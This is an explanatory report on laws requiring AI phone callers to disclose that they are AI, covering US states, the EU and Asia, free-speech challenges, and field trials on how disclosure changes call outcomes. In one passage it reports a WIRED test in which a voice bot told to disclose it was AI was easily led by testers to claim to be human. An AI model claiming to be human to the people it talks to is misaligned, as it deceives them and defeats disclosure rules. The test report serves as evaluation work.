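The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) responds to the objection that only honest callers disclose. The committee's staff accepted that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose, but argued that disclosures by everyone else would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. This is plausible for people who have never heard of AI callers. Others may become less vigilant when they hear no disclosure, as the headline readers did when a story carried no warning.

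California's AB 2905, passed in 2024, applies to automated phone calls. According to AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 2905* (2024), an automatic dialling machine may play its message only after an "unrecorded, natural voice" has told the person called who is calling and why. The live speaker must also ask whether the person agrees to hear the message, and warn them if it uses an artificial voice. AB 2905 added only the warning, and most of this rule is much older than voice cloning.

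This requirement is the most demanding of the state rules because a machine can't meet it alone. If 10,000 people pick up and each announcement takes 20 seconds, the caller's staff must spend about 56 hours talking. The rule therefore limits the number of calls as well as requiring disclosure.

AB 2905 may not apply to AI callers that hold a conversation. The law covers machines that can send out "a prerecorded message" (FindLaw, *California Code, Public Utilities Code*, 2025). An AI caller generates its sentences during the call, so a company could argue that the caller's speech isn't prerecorded. The federal TCPA avoids this problem because it covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice".

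Existing customers also get less protection. Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 2872* exempts machines that only send messages to people with an established relationship with the caller and don't dial numbers randomly or in sequence. The penalties are also modest. The 2007 version of these rules, in Justia's *2007 California Public Utilities Code Article 1. Automatic Dialing-announcing Devices* (2007), let the state's utilities regulator impose fines of up to $500 per violation and cut off the machine's phone service.

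The governor signed the third law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. It covers customer service by businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its definition of a chatbot is broad enough to include an AI that talks on the phone. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not present a chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, they must also disclose that it is artificial in the medium the customer is using, so a website notice wouldn't be enough for a phone call. The law sets no deadline for disclosure during the call.

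AB 1609 also lets customers ask for a human during business hours. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. A borrower who wants to discuss a missed payment with a person can therefore insist on it if the lender is large enough to be covered. Duplex offered a similar option in 2018.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation of AB 1609 and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under it. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they're enacted, according to GovBuddy, so companies probably have until the start of 2027 to comply.

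### Utah and Maine

Utah mostly relies on consumers to ask about AI. Under Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must disclose it if the consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or an AI.

This kind of duty helps only people who already suspect something and ask about it directly. A company could argue that "Are you real?" is too ambiguous to count as a clear request, as the researchers who studied the crisis helpline decided. "You sound a bit odd" would surely not count.

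Utah has a stricter rule for licensed occupations, such as medicine. A licensed person who uses AI to provide professional services must disclose it at the start of any "high-risk" spoken interaction. Examples include interactions in which the AI collects health or financial data, or gives personal medical or legal advice on which someone might base an important decision.

The state also encourages companies to disclose without being asked by shielding them from enforcement action under the disclosure rules if their AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. Otherwise, the state's consumer protection division can fine them up to $2,500 per violation. A company can't defend itself against other consumer protection claims by blaming the AI, so if an AI caller invents a discount, the company is responsible for the false promise.

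Maine's disclosure rule applies even if the consumer doesn't ask. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars anyone from using a chatbot or "any other computer technology" in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, unless they clearly notify the consumer that it isn't. The definition of a chatbot includes those that communicate by sound, so the law covers AI callers.

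How often Maine's disclosure duty applies to phone calls depends on how well a reasonable person can recognise an AI voice. Listeners in the experiments often mistook AI voices for human ones, so a company using a modern AI voice should assume it has to disclose. A pharmacy using an obviously robotic voice may not have to. The result is much like the exemption for simple notices that the National Consumer Law Center wanted, except that Maine would still require disclosure for a routine reminder in a very natural voice.

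Violating Maine's law counts as an unfair trade practice, and Maine House Democrats said the bill would expose companies to lawsuits by the state's attorney general. The law covers only trade, so it doesn't apply to opinion polls or campaign calls.

### Oregon and Louisiana

The Oregon Legislature's *HB 3865* (2025), a law on phone sales, regulates synthetic voices without requiring anyone to disclose them. It restricts automatic dialling machines that use a "prerecorded or synthesized voice", wording that fits an AI caller better than California's does. The message must tell people how to refuse future calls by pressing a key or speaking a one-digit code within the first 10 seconds. The machines may call only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and no more than three times in 24 hours. Companies that have dealt with the person in the past 18 months are exempt from these limits.

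Oregon also bans callers who use these machines from lying about who they are, whom they represent, why they are calling, where they are calling from, or their number. These facts help people judge whether a call is honest. Scammers will break this rule as readily as a disclosure rule, but a company that obeys it tells people more about the call than it would by saying "I'm an AI." It is less clear whether an AI caller that introduces itself as "Sarah" misrepresents its identity, because the law concerns the person behind the call and "Sarah" might only be the software's name.

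Louisiana's law is aimed at calls like the fake Biden one. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 639* (2026) requires campaign calls that are created with AI and use a public figure's voice to begin with a clear disclosure that AI created the call. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB639* (2026), the governor signed the bill on 29 May 2026 and it took effect on 1 August.

Louisiana's law requires campaign robocalls created using AI to include a disclosure only when they use a public figure's voice. *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Phelps Dunbar, describes the requirement more broadly, as applying to campaign robocalls created using AI. Under the enacted text, an AI caller with a stock voice can argue with voters without disclosing that it is AI, but a candidate who clones their own voice to greet supporters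 must disclose it.

The state's Board of Ethics can impose fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If someone had made the 9,581 fake Biden calls in Louisiana under this law, the maximum fine would be about $48 million if each call counted as a separate violation. It would be $2,500 if the whole campaign counted as one, which might not deter a political consultant.

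A caller who obeyed a disclosure law could still mislead voters. A voter who hears that AI created a message, and then hears a familiar politician's voice urging her to stay at home, may conclude that the politician's campaign used AI to record it. She learns how the recording was made but not whether the politician agreed to it.

### The European Union

The EU has the broadest rule. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The requirement covers calls the AI makes or answers, for any purpose, and protects people who take calls at work, such as restaurant staff, as well as consumers.

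The disclosure duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. The EU amended the Act shortly before then, but under Article 50 it gave extra time only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks, which people can't hear during a call.

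In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission expects AI callers to disclose that they are AI in a spoken statement at the beginning of a call, with reminders in longer calls where appropriate. It doesn't consider a special tone, which the FCC had suggested for the US, sufficient by itself. Calling the software an "assistant" isn't enough either, since a human can be an assistant too. The AI must also disclose what it is whenever the person asks or is probably confused about it. If a woman told an AI caller to say hello to its children, it would therefore have to correct her in the EU, but not in Utah.

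The European Commission says in its guidelines that AI systems carrying out tasks for someone, such as booking a table, must disclose both that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. This is the Commission's interpretation of Article 50, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

Companies need not disclose an AI when it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience. The exception is more likely to apply if the voice sounds robotic than if it sounds human. Companies can't rely on it if the audience is likely to include children, elderly people or others who may find the AI harder to recognise. Almost any company that phones the public will reach such people, so the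 exception should rarely apply to phone calls.

Since the duty falls on the company that provides the system, a small business that buys an AI caller doesn't have to write the disclosure itself. This is sensible because the provider is best placed to stop its customers from switching the disclosure off, and a law that binds only the customer does little about software that ignores its instructions to disclose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2024 test in which the magazine WIRED had a Bland AI voice bot make a mock call for a dermatologist's office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but the testers easily got it to claim to be human.

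A separate duty covers deepfakes, meaning AI-generated images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This duty falls on anyone who uses the AI professionally. It would cover a recorded message like the fake Biden call, which falls outside the duty to identify AI callers because it isn't an interactive system. The European Commission counts content as a deepfake even if it resembles only someone who could plausibly exist. On that reading, a realistic stock voice in a recorded advertisement could also need a label, even though it doesn't imitate a real person.

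National authorities enforce both duties, and the Commission's AI Office does so for AI callers that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as those Google has built on Gemini. Anyone affected can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million can therefore be fined at most €60,000.

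The AI Act also makes an exception for police, who can use undercover AI systems without disclosing them if the law authorises it. A police phone line that uses AI to take reports from the public must still disclose the AI.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China regulates the companies that generate the audio. Since September 2025, its labelling rules have required a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal at the start, the end or a suitable point in the middle of AI-generated audio. The signal in the national standard is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". It takes less time than a sentence, but only listeners who have learned it will understand it. The rules mainly cover content that spreads online, and how they apply to live phone calls is less clear. Earlier rules, in force since January 2023, require services that imitate voices or simulate human conversation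 to carry conspicuous labels if they might confuse the public.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer products or services based on generative AI must tell users so in advance, and must clearly disclose synthetic sound that is hard to distinguish from real sound. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. The Act protects "users", which may not include people who receive AI calls. If a clinic buys an AI caller, for example, the user may be the clinic rather than the patient who answers.

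The UK has no general duty to disclose an AI voice. Its rules on electronic marketing, which date from 2003, ban automated marketing calls that transmit anything other than live speech unless the subscriber has agreed to them. The caller must also identify itself and give contact details. US federal law similarly gives people some control over whether they receive these calls and requires callers to identify themselves, but does not require them to disclose that a voice is AI-generated.

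### The laws compared

| Law | What triggers AI disclosure | When | Who must disclose | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (2018) | Intent to deceive online about a sale or vote | Not specified | Whoever uses the bot | No enforcement clause of its own |
| California AB 2905 (2024) | Recorded message in an AI voice | Before the message, by a live person | Caller | Utilities regulator |
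| California AB 1609 (2026) | Reasonable person likely to be misled | Not specified | Business with revenue over $500 million | Public prosecutors |
| Utah | A clear question, or a high-risk professional service | When asked, or at the start for a high-risk service | Company, or licensed professional | Consumer protection division |
| Maine | Reasonable consumer may be misled | Not specified | Whoever uses the AI in trade | Attorney general |
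| Oregon HB 3865 (2025) | No duty | – | – | – |
| Louisiana (2026) | Campaign call using a public figure's voice | Start of call | Whoever makes the call | Board of Ethics |
| EU, AI callers | Any interactive AI, unless obvious | Start of call, and when asked | Provider of the system | National authorities, AI Office |
| EU, deepfakes | Realistic imitation | First exposure | Professional user of the AI | National authorities, AI Office |
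| China | AI-generated audio | Start, end or middle | Provider of the service | National regulators |
| South Korea | Generative AI, or realistic synthetic sound | In advance | AI company | Science ministry |
| United Kingdom | No duty | – | – | – |

None of these laws covers the opposite deception, in which a company says an AI is making a call but has a person make it. Meta did this to users of its Muse assistant, who would have had to rely on general consumer law.

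### One clinic call under four laws

Suppose a clinic with ten doctors uses an AI caller with a natural-sounding stock voice. The software calls a patient from the appointment list, gives the clinic's name, and asks whether she can still come on Thursday. It then asks whether she still takes blood thinners. She answers both questions and never asks whether she is talking to an AI.

In California, AB 2905 doesn't require the clinic to tell her that the voice is AI-generated, because she is an existing patient, the software isn't dialling numbers at random or in sequence, and the conversation arguably isn't a prerecorded message. AB 1609 doesn't require it either, because the clinic is too small. That law also exempts hospitals of any size when they communicate about patient care, including appointment scheduling.

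In Utah, whether the clinic must disclose that the caller is an AI depends on what the software asks. If it asks only about the Thursday appointment, the clinic probably doesn't have to disclose the AI, because the patient hasn't asked about it. If it also asks about her blood thinners, it collects health data, which makes the interaction high-risk. The doctor must then make sure that the call opens with a disclosure if it is part of the doctor's professional services. The clinic could argue that confirming an appointment is office work rather than medicine, but that is harder to maintain when the patient's answer affects her treatment.

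In Maine, a clinic that uses an AI voice to call a patient about an appointment probably has to tell her so, even if she doesn't ask, because the voice could easily mislead a reasonable patient. The main doubt is whether an appointment call counts as trade. A clinic that charges for its services would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

In the EU, the software must tell the patient at the beginning of the call that it is an AI, whether or not she suspects anything. The software's provider is responsible for this, or the clinic if it developed the software itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, the software must also name the clinic, which it already does. The clinic might have a duty of its own if it replaced the stock voice with a clone of the patient's doctor's voice, because that could be a deepfake.

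The same call therefore needs no disclosure in California, probably needs one in Utah only because of its second question, and needs one in Maine and the EU. A company operating in all four places could disclose at the start of every call, which would satisfy Maine and the EU and meet most of the conditions for Utah's safe harbour.

The patient can't be expected to know these rules, and because they vary from place to place, a missing disclosure is harder to interpret. As with the exemption for simple notices, an undisclosed AI voice may belong to a scammer or to an honest caller with no duty to disclose.

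### The free-speech objection

In the US, state laws that require callers to say something can be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects people from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. The challenge doesn't depend on software having rights, because a company or campaign is speaking through its AI caller and the state is dictating how it must begin. The requirement burdens the speaker because some people hang up as soon as they hear that the caller is an AI.

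Courts allow more regulation of advertising than of other speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. "This call uses an AI voice" is plainly factual. Customers' dislike of a fact is a poor reason to let a seller hide it, though a company might argue that this dislike makes the disclosure controversial.

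The Supreme Court's decision in *Riley* (1988) concerned a situation closer to phone calls. North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charity before asking them for money. The court struck this down, partly because an unfavourable figure at the start could end the conversation. But it added that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. An AI disclosure resembles that permitted statement, since it describes who or what is asking and doesn't require the speaker to argue against its own request.

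Courts also consider the length of a required disclosure. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against California for requiring unlicensed pregnancy centres to include a 29-word notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. The court found that the notice drowned out the centres' own message and that the state had shown only a hypothetical harm. An AI disclosure can be five words long, but a state would still need evidence that undisclosed AI callers mislead people. The listening experiments provide a good deal of that evidence.

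The objection is stronger for political calls. Courts protect political speech most strictly, and in 1995 the Supreme Court upheld a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. Federal appeals courts have also struck down laws in South Carolina and Montana that restricted robocalls by subject, including politics. But in 1996 an appeals court upheld California's live-announcement rule because it applied regardless of the message's subject. Louisiana's law applies only to campaign calls, which makes it more vulnerable to challenge. However, it requires a short statement instead of banning the call, and it covers only the voices of public figures, where the risk of deceiving voters is plain.

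The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early version of SB 1001 that would have made online platforms act on reports of undisclosed bots. It argued that people wrongly accused of being bots might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human. This concern matters less for phone calls, where companies already have to identify themselves. But a carelessly drafted law could wrongly require a man who speaks through a clone of his own lost voice to introduce himself as an AI.

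These arguments give lawmakers a reason to write narrow laws. A law that requires disclosure only on sales calls that might mislead someone is easier to defend in court than one covering every AI caller. But it lets more honest callers use AI without saying so, so listeners learn less when a caller doesn't disclose it.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Since 2025, the larger threat to state disclosure laws has come from the federal government. In May of that year the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected in a letter that listed laws against spam calls and laws requiring basic AI disclosures among those at risk. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. When supporters tried to revive the idea in the annual defence bill that November,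 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, and Congress left it out.

President Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, including those that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This made the free-speech objection part of the federal government's argument against state laws. Under the order, states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. It also asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

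An executive order can't override a state law; that takes an act of Congress, a court ruling, or a federal agency acting within powers Congress has given it. State rules on phone calls are also better protected than most, because the TCPA expressly preserves stricter state rules on artificial and prerecorded voices for calls within a state. State authority over calls across state lines is less settled. The attorneys general also argue on practical grounds that they handle complaints from people deceived by scammers and companies, and that Congress has not passed an AI disclosure rule to replace the state laws it might cancel.

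The threat to funding may have had more effect than the threat of lawsuits. Ungovr, a website that tracks legislation, reports that Louisiana's lawmakers filed about 18 AI bills for 2026 and withdrew roughly a third of them after the administration threatened the state's broadband money. It is unclear how many of the withdrawn bills would otherwise have passed. The bill on campaign calls still became law, perhaps because it is short and few politicians want to defend faking a politician's voice.

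As of December 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law overriding state AI rules, and no court seems to have struck down the state laws compared here. California adopted AB 1609 nine months after the executive order, with a final Assembly vote of 58 to 18. Companies that call people in several states still have to follow each state's rules.

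## Field experiments on telling people that the caller is an AI

The number of people who hang up when a call opens with "I'm an AI" matters to companies that have to say it and to lawmakers who might require it. Upfirst's call records can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because businesses that choose to disclose may differ in other ways from those that don't. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing who hears the disclosure, so that the groups are otherwise alike.

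Few researchers have randomised disclosure on real calls. Most trials compare AI callers with human ones, and either all of the AI callers disclose that they are AI or none do. This measures the combined effect of the AI's voice, its skill and whatever people know about it, so it cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. AI callers could do better than human ones even if disclosure put many people off.

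### Selling loan renewals

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from a human worker or an automated caller. The automated caller said it was a machine at the start of the call, after the conversation, after the customer's decision, or never. Both kinds of caller kept to a tightly structured conversation. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated debt collectors, reports that the company was offering to renew a loan on attractive terms and that customers answered within a minute.

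When the automated caller never disclosed that it was an AI, it sold as often as the company's proficient workers and four times as often as its inexperienced ones. A one-sentence disclosure at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by almost 80%, to slightly below that of the inexperienced workers.

Calls that opened with the disclosure were also much shorter. The drop in sales remained after the researchers accounted for hang-ups, so people who stayed on the line must have bought less too. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attributed this to prejudice against machines, since the same software had sold as much as proficient workers when customers didn't know it was a machine. Their explanation is fair as a judgment of the software's selling, but equal sales don't show that it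 served customers equally well.

The penalty was smaller among customers who had used AI before, which suggests it may have shrunk as AI assistants became common. But the researchers couldn't assign experience at random, and people who were using AI apps in 2019 probably differed from other customers in many ways.

In *Chatbots can help improve sales* (Fox School of Business, 2020), Luo also went a little beyond the result when he warned that sales could fall by nearly 80% if a customer "realizes it's just a robot on the line" or if the caller discloses it. The trial tested only disclosure. Customers who work it out for themselves halfway through a call may react differently, because they have already heard some of the offer and may resent not having been told.

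### Offering loads to truck drivers

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) seems to report the only later trial on real calls that clearly randomises the disclosure. The trial took place no later than 2022. A Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads used an automated dispatcher to call 11,000 of its drivers and ask whether they could take a particular load. The trial randomly assigned each driver to one of six groups. In two groups, the dispatcher disclosed what it was at the start of the call. In four, it tried to sound more human by using fillers such as "that, uh", interjections such as "well", or both.

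The table shows how three of the groups differed, in percentage points, from drivers who heard a plain voice with no disclosure.

| Version of the call | Responded to the call | Showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voice, with disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Fillers and interjections, no disclosure | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Fillers and interjections, with disclosure | +1.8 (could be chance) | +15.0 |

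The estimates imply that about 85% of drivers responded to the plain voice without a disclosure and 74% with one. But disclosure had no detectable effect on call length or interest in the load, and the margin of error allows for a fall in interest of at most two or three points. Most of the drivers put off by the disclosure probably didn't want the load anyway.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a more human manner may counteract the effect of disclosure. It makes up for the lost responses, but it doesn't seem to make drivers mind the disclosure any less. Disclosure raised the share of drivers who didn't respond from about 15% to 26% with the plain voice and from about 8% to 13% with fillers and interjections, a factor of roughly 1.75 in both cases.

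Google's engineers had defended Duplex's "um" by saying that people hung up on a stilted voice, and this trial supports them. The fillers raised drivers' interest in the load whether or not they had just heard that the caller was automated. The researchers think the fillers work by increasing trust, since drivers also told the more humanlike dispatcher more about themselves. But fillers should work for a fraudster too, because they aren't evidence that the load exists or that the caller works for the platform.

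### Timing and wording

Disclosing later softened the penalty in the sales trial. A customer who learns that the caller is an AI after the conversation but before she decides can judge it by what it has just said. Telling her only after she buys almost guarantees good sales, because the company withholds the fact until all she can do is cancel. New Neuromarketing's *Are chatbots catching up to human salesmen?* nevertheless advises companies to disclose after the customer has decided. The European Commission expects a spoken statement at the beginning of the call, which this would not satisfy.

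The effect of wording is harder to study because a disclosure usually contains more than one piece of information. The truck dispatcher's opening line translates as "I am an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics". It disclosed that the caller was an AI, named the company one turn earlier than the other scripts did, and mentioned customer service, which a busy driver may take for the start of a sales pitch. The 11-point drop is the combined effect of all three. The word "AI" alone would have caused a larger drop if hearing the company's name early reassured drivers, or a smaller one if "customer service" put them off. In the next turn the caller described itself as "the dispatcher", as it did in every group, and some drivers may have thought that a person had taken over.

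*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial that tests wording more directly. An AI calls about 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. All of them hear its name and the purpose of the call, and half also hear a sentence that justifies using an AI, for instance that it means an earlier appointment. The main outcome is whether the customer books. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, gives no results.

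Even once there are results, the trial might be hard to interpret. It is unclear from the entry whether the standard greeting mentions AI. If it doesn't, the extra sentence both discloses the AI and justifies its use, and the two effects could cancel out. The entry also contains conflicting accounts of the randomization, first a coin flip for each customer and then one greeting for everyone due a call on the same day. If the second is right, the trial compares at most 26 days with one another, and a few bad days could look like an effect of the wording.

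### Job interviews with an AI that always discloses

The largest trial of AI callers did not vary whether the AI identified itself as one. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna said at the start of the interview that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a test score, and decided whom to hire. Of about 67,000 eligible applications, 53,660 went directly to a human or AI interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

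Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by humans, although the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in one for at least a month. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the people hired were no less productive than those hired after human interviews. Applicants found the AI less natural but were about as willing to recommend the company to a friend, and 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% after human interviews.

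After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid position as the recruitment company's chief AI economist. The company had no part in the analysis, and he and Henkel had registered their plan in advance, which limits how much this connection could have influenced the results.

The trial shows that an AI caller can disclose itself at once and still do the job well. It doesn't show that disclosure was harmless, because an undisclosed AI might have done even better. The closest the trial comes to measuring the harm directly is that 5% of the applicants assigned to the AI ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to one. Another 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems. Applicants also have far more reason to stay on the line than someone who gets an unsolicited call from a lender, since they could lose a job by hanging up.

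### Collecting debts

Choi and colleagues compared automated and human callers at a Chinese online lender. Borrowers could easily recognise the automated caller's voice as synthetic, so most presumably knew what it was whether or not it told them. Each month the lender took a random 10% of newly late debts above 300 yuan (about $42) and gave half to the automated caller until the fifth day after the due date, after which humans took over. Humans handled the other half throughout.

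By day 5, the automated caller had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers contacted by the automated caller were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. When a weak human caller made the first contact, the shortfall disappeared within days. This suggests that contact from the automated caller did some damage beyond what its poor collection skills would explain.

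In the first call that each borrower answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the automated caller within 10 seconds than on a human. But conversations with the automated caller were 31 seconds shorter on average, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Those who did promise a machine were less likely to keep their word. The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed to break it.

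Some of the gap must come from the software. It sorted the borrower's words into seven categories and chose a matching reply, which is much cruder than what a 2026 AI caller can do. Human callers also made nearly one more call a day. To allow for this, the researchers compared promises on first calls only, but the extra calls could still have affected the repayment totals.

Undisclosed AI callers did much better in another pair of randomised trials, also in loan collection. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, they outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. Neither study varied the disclosure while keeping the software the same, so the better results could be due to different software rather than to borrowers not knowing that the caller was an AI.

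### Asking survey questions

Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, had an AI caller phone 104 members of a paid US survey panel in April 2025. In the introduction, it told everyone that it was an AI and gave them the chance to stop. Of the 70 who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction, 41 answered at least one question and 30 finished the survey.

No human interviewers called a comparable group, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 29 were avoiding the AI and how many were avoiding a survey that could take half an hour. When the same AI caller phoned the same panel that March, 42% of those who picked up got past the introduction, compared with 59% in April. It disclosed that it was an AI both times. Between the two rounds, the researchers reduced its delays and stopped it from stuttering, but they also moved the calls from a weekend to weekdays.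 How well an AI caller opens the conversation may therefore matter as much as the disclosure.

Disclosure may also affect how people hear the rest of the call. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that people who know they are talking to an AI have less patience with its pauses. According to the review, the effect of AI interviewers on response rates is an open question.

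People in the call centre business quote starker figures. CX Today's *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust* reports a claim that, across millions of calls, people abandon 3% to 5% of calls with human agents and nearly 30% of calls with a disclosed AI. Companies don't assign calls to AI at random, so the gap could partly reflect the kinds of call they give it.

### Purpose, relationship and year

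| Trial | Purpose of the call | People called | Disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Selling a loan renewal | Existing customers | Varied | About 80% fewer purchases when it came first |
| Xu and colleagues | Offering work | Registered drivers | Varied | 11 points fewer responses, no detectable change in interest |
| Grabe and Lübke | Arranging appointments | Customers | Adds a reason for using AI | None posted |
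| Choi and colleagues | Collecting debts | Borrowers | Not varied, voice plainly synthetic | 21 points fewer promises to pay than with human callers |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Job interviews | Applicants | To everyone, at the start | 12% more offers than with human interviewers |
| Leybzon and colleagues | Survey | Paid panel members | To everyone, at the start | 41% of those who picked up left during the introduction |

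The AI does best when the person called wants something from the call. Applicants want a job and drivers want a load, while a borrower behind on payments would prefer not to be called. A sales call falls somewhere in between. This pattern is plausible, but six trials can't establish it, because they also differ in country, software and year. Only two trials with results varied the disclosure, and both date from 2022 or earlier, when automated callers were much less capable and people were less used to talking to them. The 80% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a sales call in December 2026, but there is no newer one.

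In all of these trials, the person called had already dealt with the company, applied to it or joined its panel. Nobody seems to have randomised an AI disclosure on calls to strangers. Strangers have less reason to trust the caller, so a disclosure could put off more of them. It could also make little difference, because so many of them would hang up anyway.

### Fraud, dislike or doubts about competence

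People might turn away from a disclosed AI because they suspect a scam, dislike talking to machines, or expect a machine to do the job badly. A company could prove its identity to people who fear fraud and demonstrate its AI's abilities to people who doubt them. It could do little for people who dislike talking to machines except provide a person.

Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that customers penalise a disclosed AI caller because they doubt its competence and empathy, since customers rated it lower on both. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who dislikes machines or suspects a fraud is likely to mark the caller down on everything, including competence. The penalty is smaller when disclosure comes late, which fits the competence explanation because customers have by then heard how well the caller performs. It also fits the other explanations, because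 after a minute of pleasant conversation a customer may have stopped worrying about scams or may find it awkward to back out.

Dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation, because 78% of applicants in the interview trial chose the AI when they had a choice. These applicants had lower language and analytical scores on average, so some may have hoped that a machine would be an easier audience, although a human recruiter made the decision either way. The debt collection trial hints at another explanation, that borrowers felt less obliged to do what an automated caller asked. They listened to it rather than rushing to hang up, which they might have done if they had feared fraud or hated machines.

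None of these trials tested for fear of fraud, even though respondents in Ofcom's survey gave a robotic voice as a reason for suspicion. A bank could test for it by calling four groups of customers about a loan renewal. Two groups would get a notice in the bank's app just before the call, so that they know it is genuine. The caller would disclose that it is an AI to one of those groups and to one of the other two. If disclosure cut the renewal rate from 20% to 5% without the notice but only from 20% to 18% with it, fear of fraud would explain most of the drop without the notice. If the drop were the same with or without the notice, fear of fraud would explain little of it.

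Another group could hear the disclosure along with the AI's track record, such as how many renewals it has handled without errors. This should win over customers who doubt the AI's competence, but not those who want to talk to a person. Such trials are expensive because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many calls as detecting a single effect of the same size.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that tested two parts of a disclosure separately in text chats. In it, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Some first saw a label saying that it was an AI, others saw a statement that it intended to persuade them, and the rest saw neither. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. The AI label told participants little that was new, since 98%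 of those who saw no disclosure also knew that they were chatting with an AI.

Fewer people would guess on the phone that they are dealing with an AI, so an AI label should have more effect there. But the intent behind a call may matter more to people who answer than whether the voice is AI-generated, and "I'm calling to sell you a loan" would also warn them about a human salesman. Asking people after a call whether they heard a disclosure may give unreliable answers, since 29.5% of the participants in the experiment who had seen no disclosure remembered seeing an AI label.

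### Two ways to read a hang-up

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to prejudice against a competent machine, and describe late disclosure as a way to reduce the loss. Someone who supports disclosure could interpret the same numbers differently. If 80 of every 100 buyers would not have bought had they known they were talking to an AI, then the undisclosed caller made most of its sales to people who lacked a fact that mattered to them. On this reading, withholding that fact inflated sales, and disclosure corrected the distortion.

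The right reading depends partly on what those customers lost. Customers who refused the loan renewal because of the voice lost money if it was a good deal, but the disclosure protected them if it was a poor one. Sales figures don't show which it was. Researchers could follow the customers for a year and compare how many in each group repaid easily. They could also tell some buyers about the AI the next day and let them cancel for free. If few cancelled, the use of AI probably hadn't mattered much to them. The offer would have to be real and easy to accept, because most people won't go to any trouble to undo a small purchase.

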